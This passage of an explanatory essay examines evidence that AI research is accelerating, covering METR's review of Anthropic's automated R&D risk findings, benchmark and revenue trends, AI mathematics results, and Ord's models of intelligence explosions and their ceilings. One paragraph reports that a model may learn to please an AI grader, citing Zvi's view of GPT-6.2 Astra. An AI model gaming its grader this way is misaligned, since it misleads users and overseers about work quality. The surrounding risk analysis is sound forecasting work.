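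Anthropic said in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, so the statement was barely true. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing in early November that it might cross the threshold imminently, and Rodriguez reports that a later filing said it had.

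### Other ways to read the graph

The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and that bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for such a jump, he estimates a speed-up factor of only about 1.4. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted both a jump at Mythos and a change in slope, and found that a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the scores quite well. Both estimates are lower than they would be without the jump, but they still show some acceleration.

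If the jump came from extra compute, progress could slow again. *over eight months of progress in two* includes a guess that Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations to train, which may have been above the trend for Anthropic's models. The guess could be much too high, because Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Mythos may be an exception, though.

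Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the graph was never METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic allowed METR to publish. This is a fair defence of METR, but nobody outside the two organisations can check it.

Anthropic could also have sped up because it adopted a new training method later than its rivals did. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) notes that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, which might be a delayed effect of the same method.

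Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to AI help with research, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, and OpenAI kept up its faster pace afterwards. This weakens the argument, made in support of METR's view, that a new method could have started Anthropic's acceleration but couldn't have kept it going for a year. METR's account allows for a new method in late 2025, so the disagreement is over why progress was still fast in October 2026. METR's reasons on that point are redacted.

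Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with other companies' models instead of with Anthropic's earlier ones. METR says Anthropic may have been catching up, or rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the public data expecting to cast doubt on the doubling, but ended up convinced of it.

According to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, two other economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR's finding, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and a company can also speed up by hiring more people, buying more data or running more experiments.

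The result also depends on the baseline. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If the normal rate were a fifth higher than the one METR used, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

The index could overstate how much AI progress has sped up. Its benchmarks consist of verifiable tasks, which suit reinforcement learning, so scores could rise twice as fast while abilities on messier tasks improve at the old pace. The index can also understate progress, because scores can't rise much on a test that models have nearly mastered. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that AI's scores on mathematics tests haven't accelerated much, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

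The scores are good evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster on tasks like those in the tests. No single alternative explanation accounts for all of the apparent speed-up, though several together might account for most of it. The public evidence that AI caused most of the speed-up is much weaker.

### The longer trends

The industry's best score on the ECI also began rising faster in 2024. According to nostalgebraist, it rose at a roughly constant rate before reasoning models and at another, about twice as fast, after them. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the newer rate at about 14 points a year.

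More recent scores are above that trend. A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 would reach about 167 or 168 in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. By this rough calculation, the model was five or six months ahead of the trend. One high score could be luck, but this one comes from Epoch AI's public index and doesn't depend on Anthropic's internal figures.

Growth in time horizons also sped up in 2024. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its task set at the start of 2026, estimated that they were now doubling about every three and a half months, or growing about tenfold a year.

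The same essay predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. A lab that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase the amount tenfold by moving some chips over. Once the share is 50%, the lab can at most double the amount without buying more chips or using its chips more efficiently. A new training method can therefore produce several years of unusually fast progress without AI speeding up research.

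Time horizons can't show whether progress sped up again in 2026, because the best models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure. Revenue is another measure, and it doesn't depend on tests, since customers presumably pay more for AI that does more for them. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

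Total revenue can accelerate like this without any company's growth rate rising. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the overall growth rate moved towards Anthropic's. Revenue would be evidence of a real acceleration only if Anthropic kept growing tenfold a year after it had become most of the market.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

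Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and investment in its organisation.

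Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November. According to The News International, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Both statements could be true. As ideas get harder to find, AI could be supplying the extra research effort that keeps the pace steady, which would make it a major factor in every gain. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind. But only the October account included measurements, so it deserves more weight than the November one until the lab publishes an update.

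DeepMind is also a useful comparison for Anthropic because it had strong AI tools too. Having good coding agents evidently isn't enough to double a lab's pace. Either Anthropic had better agents, used them much better, or got part of its speed-up from something else.

### Results outside the benchmarks

Naam argued in September that the feedback loop was too weak to sustain itself. In November he makes a different argument, that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. If each doubling of time horizons corresponds to five ECI points, Anthropic's 29 points a year would mean that time horizons grow more than fiftyfold in a year.

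Naam compares such projections with records of real work inside two AI companies. At Google, the longest tasks at which agents succeed 80% of the time would take a person about 9 minutes, and at OpenAI about 16 minutes. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons inferred from ECI scores are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

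These gaps show that benchmarks are a poor guide to what AI can do in a real lab, but they don't show that progress is slow. If real horizons were always a thirty-third of benchmark horizons, they would double at the same rate and stay about five doublings behind. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends predicted.

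The measured horizon depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success standard. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. With a 50% standard, the October horizon would be around two hours instead of 16 minutes. The agents have become much better at long tasks but still fail too often on short ones to meet the 80% standard.

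Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for running finished models. Researchers may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. Even so, Naam's data are a strong reason not to infer from ECI scores how long AI can work alone.

Another approach is to count discoveries. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 note by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, examines public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have raised the rate. These records avoid some of the problems with benchmarks, because a new proof or security flaw counts as a discovery whether or not a developer trained its model for the test.

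Discovery counts also have problems. If a company spends ten times as much on searching for software flaws, it will probably find more of them even with the same model. Mythos found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, which shows that AI can find far more than it could before, but not how much faster AI research is going. Algorithms are the most relevant of the three fields to the feedback loop, but AI companies keep many of their best ones secret.

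### Why a doubled pace may go no further

Doubling a company's overall rate of progress takes much more than doubling its researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better software, researchers must then become four to nine times as productive, which is the square of the software speedup.

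Cotra then raises the estimate to around 10, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Her figure is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but it depends heavily on her assumption about labour. If labour counts for only a third of research effort, as its share of spending suggests, the earlier range of 4 to 9 becomes 8 to 27. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in March, so METR's conclusion holds only if the gain has risen very steeply since then or other causes played a larger role.

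AI's contribution must also keep growing for the faster pace to last. Suppose that research effort has to double each time software quality doubles, and that new staff and chips have been doubling that effort every year. For software to keep improving twice as fast, research effort must double every six months. Staff and chips supply one doubling a year, so AI has to supply the other. If AI's contribution stopped growing, progress would gradually return to its old rate.

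A loop that can't sustain itself could still produce this result. Imagine that new staff and chips would raise a lab's models by 10 points over some period, and that each point makes research productive enough to add another half a point. The 10 points lead to 5 more, those lead to 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. AI has doubled the pace, but progress doesn't keep accelerating, and it would fade if the lab stopped adding staff and chips. In general:

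speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − strength of the loop)

METR's central speed-up figure of 1.9 corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.47, and its wider range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to 0.23 to 0.67. These strengths hold if the loop caused the whole speed-up and the pace has settled. The strengths of 0.2 and 0.6 from Cunningham and colleagues' calibration would give speed-ups of 1.25 and 2.5, on either side of METR's central figure.

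The formula gives an answer below 1 for any lasting speed-up, so it can't show that the loop is below the self-sustaining threshold of 1. A loop stronger than 1 would also double the pace of progress before tripling and quadrupling it. Only the stronger loop would keep raising the pace without faster growth in staff and chips. METR found signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, and it couldn't rule out much faster progress within six months.

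A further speed-up would take time to appear in the scores. Anthropic's models will gain about 14 or 15 points in the next six months if the company's pace stays at 29 points a year, and about 17 if the pace is on course to double again within a year. A single unusually good or bad model could hide a difference that small.

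## Whether gains in checkable work carry over to everything else

Anthropic's doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, but most work isn't well specified. Superintelligence would have to exceed the best humans at practically all intellectual work, so a rapid rise depends heavily on whether an AI that improves quickly at code and mathematics also improves at planning a clinical trial or running a company.

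### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad ones, which don't. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration doesn't include broad capabilities, so an AI could be very bad at negotiating a contract and still sustain the acceleration.

How fast broad capabilities grow depends on what could be called the pass-through, the percentage by which they rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%:

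growth in broad capabilities = growth in algorithmic efficiency × pass-through

Suppose the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises by 15% each time efficiency doubles. If the pass-through stays the same, the growth rate of broad capabilities also rises by 15% per doubling. But if the pass-through falls by 19% per doubling, the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by about 7%, because 1.15 × 0.81 is about 0.93. The lab's algorithmic progress would then keep speeding up while its AI's progress at everything else slowed down.

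The pass-through could fall if practical fields run short of training data. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, though they admit that their distinction between the two is too clean. Mathematics, games and much of programming would probably speed up along with AI research. Narrow progress could also suddenly become broad. An AI working only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from very few examples while in use, which would help most in fields where examples are scarce.

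### Why mathematics and code come first

In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training compares each one with the rest of its group:

advantage = score − average score of the group

Suppose a model attempts a proof 64 times, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. If 4 attempts succeed, the average score is about 0.06. An attempt's advantage is its score minus this average, so each success has an advantage of 0.94 and each failure −0.06. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 64 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need a huge supply of problems that the model can solve some of the time and whose answers are easy to check. Mathematics and code provide such problems.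 The method also doesn't need an expert to demonstrate the solution, so human ability doesn't limit what the model can learn.

By contrast, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Testing a group of 64 attempts at this task would mean starting 64 businesses. Finding out whether even one attempt was good could take a year, and the result might still owe a lot to luck.

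When work can't be checked automatically, developers can have another AI grade it, but the model may then learn to please the grader. Zvi thinks this has happened to GPT-6.2 Astra, which he finds very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

### Beyond the best mathematicians

In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks,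 according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and doesn't yet understand all of its arguments.

The proof is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to check by reading. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel tests every step against basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another. The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about, so the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library checked that separately. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they certified both the statement and the proof a day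 after the release.

The Riemann hypothesis was one of many results. In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) called AI superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. AIs, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens in the previous few months, and djbinder saw no precedent for this in the history of science. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) had argued that AI's results were either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques. The Riemann result is a proof, so it isn't a counterexample. Mathematicians are still working through it, so it's hard to judge whether it is a new use of known techniques, and people also get a long way by reusing those.

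Easy checking affects how AI can be used as well as how it learns. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems and published solutions to 372 in October, with each solution taking an average of about three hours of computing. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that, by one ranking, the results covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. A 9% success rate would be disastrous for a surgeon, but it is extraordinary in mathematics, where failed attempts do little harm and a computer can discard them. However, only 127 of the solutions came with machine-checked proofs, and OpenAI has since withdrawn three manuscripts, all of which lacked them.

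Some of the October results were in theoretical computer science, which is closer to AI research. Multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers takes roughly *n* to the power ω (omega) steps, and most of the computation in training and running AI is this kind of multiplication. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, found that six improvements since 2010 had lowered the best proven value of ω by a total of 0.0024, to about 2.371. OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large. Nobody has found a case where the new method is faster in practice, so it has not contributed to the feedback loop so far.

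METR's note also gives a reason to doubt that work will progress rapidly just because it is easy to check. Discoveries of security flaws had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026, compared with 6 in all of 2025. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic efficiency, all of which a computer can check automatically. These included training small AI models, compressing text and playing chess. Heavier spending on the search for flaws, or secrecy about algorithms, could explain part of the difference.

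### How long it took to cross the human range

In 1967 the program Mac Hack VI entered a chess tournament for humans and played like a modest amateur. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, 30 years later. Go programs took even longer to get from beating novices in the late 1960s to AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016. The final gains came much faster. In 2014 a leading Go program still needed a four-stone head start to beat a top-ranked professional, and two years later AlphaGo needed none.

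AI crossed the range in mathematics far faster than in either game. In 2023, leading models struggled with arithmetic, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. By July 2025, several could solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls this the tipping point. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 16 months later. Timothy Gowers, a leading mathematician quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, said that during 2026 AI had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to near that of a top researcher.

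These intervals don't give a rule for other fields, because how long AI takes to cross the human range depends on how fast developers add compute and improve methods, and nobody was increasing spending on chess computers severalfold a year. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory wasn't evidence about how well AI could do other work. The models that now prove theorems are general, so people can test them on other work too.

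### Messier work

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes one such test, which uses real spreadsheets and reports. In one assignment, the model must work out how much California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. On OpenAI's own test of longer projects in consulting, finance and design, it scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. Mollick thinks Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, though it still falls well behind them in important parts of many tasks.

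Progress therefore extends beyond mathematics and code. But these tests are tidier than most jobs. The AI is given the question and the files, and it doesn't have to win over a difficult client or keep the result working for a year.

Good results on professional work also don't show how much of the gain carried over from checkable work, because developers train models directly on professional tasks. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI trained Astra to follow the templates professionals use for slides, spreadsheets and documents. If each new field needs its own training like this, broad progress will depend on how quickly developers can create that training.

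Robotics offers cleaner evidence that gains carry over. According to Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says Fable 5.2 became much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it had never been explicitly trained to do. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 64.9% in a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. A simulation is easier than a real kitchen or laboratory, but Cunningham and colleagues' narrow acceleration would not include this kind of gain.

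There is also evidence against carry-over. Fable 5.2, run below its highest setting, and GPT-6.2 Astra both score 62 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But Mollick found that Fable instantly understood what he wanted when he asked it to turn a small keyboard into a game console, while Zvi finds Astra poor at understanding what a user wants. These are two users' impressions from different tasks, but they suggest that models can match each other on benchmarks and differ a lot in judgement. The failures of agents at open-ended AI research suggest the same. Developers could measure carry-over better by excluding some kinds of professional work from training, then checking whether new models improve at that work as fast as they do at mathematics.

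### From superhuman research to changes in the world

Even an AI that was superhuman at all research might not change the world quickly because, as Chan and colleagues point out, it takes time to run experiments, set up supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulations. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that fields will be harder for AI the further they are from pure deduction. In physics, several theories may be consistent with everything known, and physicists can only choose between them by running an experiment.

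Faster thinking can achieve little by itself, and Moderna's Covid vaccine is a good example. The company designed the vaccine within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved less than a week. American regulators did not authorise it until December, after trials in tens of thousands of people.

Tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people can't fully put into words, is another obstacle. A technician may know how to keep a difficult cell culture alive without having written down how, so no model can have learned it from text. Organisations are also slow to change. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only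 1.4% over the next three. The survey is better evidence of how slowly firms had adopted earlier models than of what current models could do.

The reply is that many of these delays exist because expert labour is scarce and expensive. A lab with unlimited expert help could plan each experiment more carefully, run more of them at once and have the regulatory paperwork ready the day a trial ends. Better predictions can also replace some experiments. For example, gene therapies are carried into cells by protein shells called capsids. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 accurately modelled 28 of the 34 capsids it attempted, and biologists could use such models to avoid making shells that won't work. Expert AI could also draw out technicians' tacit knowledge by watching them work and asking questions at every step.

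Covid vaccines support this side of the argument too. Vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, but these took less than one, partly because governments paid for factories before trial results were in and regulators reviewed data as it arrived. But that speed took political will and a great deal of money as well as expertise, and cheap AI labour wouldn't automatically supply the will or the money.

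Suppose a new medicine takes ten years to develop: four for design and analysis, three for experiments and trials, and three for manufacturing and approval. If AI does the design and analysis instantly and changes nothing else, the medicine takes six years. If AI also halves the time for the other two stages, it takes three. Believers and sceptics could agree about how intelligent the AI is and still disagree about which of these will happen.

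We can find out by tracking how long projects take from start to finish in fields that need physical tests, and how many promising candidates are waiting to be tested. If the delays are mostly fixed, the queue will grow as AI produces more candidates, and each candidate will take about as long to test and approve as before. If cheap expertise shortens the delays, testing and approval will speed up too. In the ten-year example, faster desk work alone could cut the total to six years, but not to four.

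## How abrupt the rise could be and where it would stop

In Jones's equation, if r is above 1, the quality of a fully automated lab's software becomes infinite on a definite date, though the equation must stop holding before then. Ord points out that the equation leaves out growth that keeps speeding up without becoming infinite. He thinks a real intelligence explosion is more likely to follow that pattern.

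### Three kinds of rapid growth

The table compares three imaginary AIs that all start with a capability of 2.

| Kind of growth | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: capability doubles every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Faster than exponential: capability squares every year | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| Infinite in finite time: each doubling takes half as long as the last | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 8 | infinite |

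In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a case like the last one. He supposed that computing speed doubled every two years and that AI took over the work of maintaining that pace. Once speed had doubled, the AIs doing this work would run twice as fast and need only a year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. Even with infinitely many doublings, the total time, including the first two years, would be only four years.

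A curve that reaches infinity in a finite time can look unremarkable for much of it. Solomonoff's curve is still below ordinary exponential growth after three years, and it overtakes the squaring curve only about an hour before it reaches infinity.

Ord gives a general test for whether a curve like this reaches infinity. Write the speed of improvement as a function of capability, dA/dt = f(A). Each small gain then takes a time equal to the gain divided by f(A), and adding up all the gains from today's level upwards gives:

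time to reach infinity = ∫ dA ÷ f(A)

If f(A) is A², the total is finite. If f(A) is A × log A, the total is infinite, and capability grows like the squaring AI in the table. The second case could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their community grows. Ray Kurzweil preferred it because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But it needs fairly exact conditions, and Ord says these could easily fail to hold if ideas get even slightly harder to find.

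### The time it takes to go around the loop

The middle kind of growth becomes much more likely once we allow for delays. An AI has to finish building a better system before that system can do any research, whereas in Jones's equation every improvement helps with the next one immediately.

Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker has the same structure. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are usually too short to notice. In AI research, a step can take seconds for a change to the tools around a model, months for a new training run, or decades for a new way of making chips. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time.

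Suppose each round of self-improvement takes at least a month. The AI can then complete at most 48 rounds in four years. Because each round improves it by a finite amount, its capability after four years must also be finite, however large the improvements are. For its capability to become infinite in a finite time, the rounds would have to keep getting shorter, quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time.

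Ord turns this into a theorem. If *Tₙ* is the length of the *n*th trip and *ΔAₙ* is the gain in capability from it, then:

*A* becomes infinite at a finite time if and only if Σ*Tₙ* is finite and Σ*ΔAₙ* is infinite

For capability to reach infinity in a finite time, the lengths of all the trips must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up without limit. Far exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. For example, an AI that squares its capability every month never reaches infinity, because its trips don't get shorter. Gains of 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on are enough to reach it if the trips shorten fast enough.

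The roboticist Hans Moravec had worked out roughly how fast that is in papers from 1999 and 2003. If the second trip takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long and so on, the total time grows without limit. If the later trips instead take a quarter, a ninth and a sixteenth as long as the first, and so on, infinitely many trips fit into about 1.6 times the length of the first.

With a minimum generation time, computing speed in Solomonoff's example never becomes infinite, but it still grows very fast. If the minimum is one month, the first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would otherwise take about three weeks, but it and every later doubling take a month. From then on, computing speed grows about 4,000-fold a year.

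The theorem rules out one shape of curve, but it doesn't make a rapid rise any safer. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

The theorem is more useful as a guide to what to measure. Most estimates of how fast AI could improve itself use doubling times, which mix how long each round of self-improvement takes (the generation time) with how much it achieves. Ord suggests governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning.

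Recent growth rates can't settle the question. If capability grew 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continued in this pattern, it would clearly be accelerating but would never reach infinity. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole future course, and a few years of data cover only a small part of that. An r above 1 is therefore some evidence of an explosion to come, but it can't show how long the acceleration would last.

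### From human speed to machine speed to a plateau

Ord sketches how a rise with a minimum generation time might go. At first, people do all the research and AI improves exponentially at its familiar rate. As AI takes over the work, each generation takes less time and the growth rate climbs. Once generations reach their minimum time, growth becomes exponential again, at the faster pace of AI-run research. Finally, AI approaches some ceiling and levels off.

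This sequence assumes that each trip multiplies capability by the same factor. If each trip added a fixed amount instead, progress at machine speed would be linear. Anthropic's doubled pace would fit either the stage at which the growth rate is climbing or a one-off improvement.

A simple equation for the levelling-off is:

growth rate = k × (1 − A/K)

where *K* is the ceiling and *k* is the growth rate far below it. When AI has reached 1% of its ceiling, growth has slowed by only 1%, which nobody could detect. If capability was doubling every month, it would reach half of the ceiling less than seven months later. Steady growth is therefore poor evidence that the ceiling is far away.

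Ord lists several possible ceilings, from the highest to the lowest:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments to learn about the world, and it can't predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- Resources are finite. Our solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
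- The best possible neural network may be far below what another kind of program could do with the same compute.
- Training data contains little about some skills, especially those that people can't put into words.
- The first system in the chain may have weaknesses that its successors can't escape.

The higher limits would allow superintelligence, but the lower ones might not. Two intelligence explosions could also end at different levels if they began with different systems.

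Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue in *From AGI to ASI* that intelligence can in principle extend far beyond the human level. They use AIXI, an imaginary agent defined mathematically, as the upper limit. It considers every hypothesis about its surroundings that a computer could represent, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the best expected results. AIXI outperforms every other agent on average across all possible tasks, but no computer can run it.

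We can infer little from such limits about what a superintelligence could do in practice. Playing provably perfect chess would take an impossible amount of computation, but programs that use good approximations beat every human player. To rule out a cure for ageing, for example, we would need to know that no good approximation exists, and we can rarely prove that in advance.

One of the lower possible limits on AI is what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. Today's AI learns mostly from concepts that people have already worked out, so it may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observations. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 don't settle whether the barrier is real, because mathematicians don't have to extract their concepts from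 measurements. If it is real, AI might have to test new concepts against the physical world, and the rise would slow to the speed of experiments.

A lack of good tests could have a similar effect. Developers need to know whether a change has improved a model, and nobody knows how to measure general intelligence far above human level. Genewein and colleagues suggest using progress on open scientific problems instead, but that feedback would be slow and noisy.

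### Many copies instead of one genius

Even if individual AIs stopped improving at about the human level, a large group of them might surpass it, just as people achieve far more in companies and research fields than they could alone.

By Genewein and colleagues' rough standard, a superintelligence would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it would need at most a tenth of the time. This is a much higher bar than far exceeding the best individual humans.

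They estimate how quickly such a group could grow from three trends. Hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, spending on it grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra chips. If that continued for ten years, a company that can run one copy of an AI today could run 10 billion copies, more than the number of people alive.

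Investment may not keep growing at that rate. But better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a given AI workload by at least a factor of four each year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. On these trends alone, AI labour would become abundant over several years rather than months.

It is much less certain what a group of human-level AIs could do with all this compute. If the copies think alike, adding more may help little, as Trammell argued about research teams. Genewein and colleagues treat this as an open question and give neither a date nor a probability for superintelligence. Their trends are also uncertain, and errors in the three growth rates multiply. Raising each rate by 20% would turn 11-fold yearly growth into about 19-fold.

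### When the measure creates the explosion

Part of the disagreement about how abrupt the rise would be comes from the choice of scale. Suppose an AI makes a mistake every 10 hours on average, then every 100 hours, then every 1,000. Its chance of finishing a one-hour task without a mistake rises from about 90% to 99% to 99.9%. The time between mistakes would go to infinity on the date the success rate reached 100%, even if nothing else about the AI were extraordinary.

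Ord notes that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between mistakes. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, at any length, but the AI might still be bad at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas. Even unlimited effective compute might not help much with work that nobody knows how to score.

Switching between a scale and its logarithm matters less. It can make linear progress look exponential, or the reverse, as with chess ratings. But it doesn't affect whether progress reaches infinity, because a number grows without limit whenever its logarithm does.

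The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, ran into the same difficulty with its original method, which used time horizons to predict when AI would take over all coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they began to look for alternatives because nobody knew what horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. Another reason was that people disagreed about whether the trend would bend upwards, which led to very different predicted dates.

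They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.5, and the forecast depends on how long that extra speed takes to double. This measure is closer to what matters for the feedback loop, but it relies on productivity estimates, which people tend to get wrong.

### What the forecasts depend on

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give about a 60% chance that a software-driven explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. The results of their simulation depend on r (the returns to software research), how much full automation speeds up research at the start, and how far software can improve before it reaches a ceiling.

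The ceiling is the most speculative of these estimates. The researchers asked various people how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become, and had others review the answers. One of the researchers later accepted in a comment that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulation. A wider range would make the most dramatic intelligence explosions more likely. Nobody can check the forecast's accuracy yet, because it only applies once AI has taken over AI research.

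In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Together they imply that the second milestone could follow the first within months.

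METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest reason for the change. The team used it to calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, then used several methods to estimate when AI could replace the best researchers.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how productive staff say AI makes them | mid-2028 |
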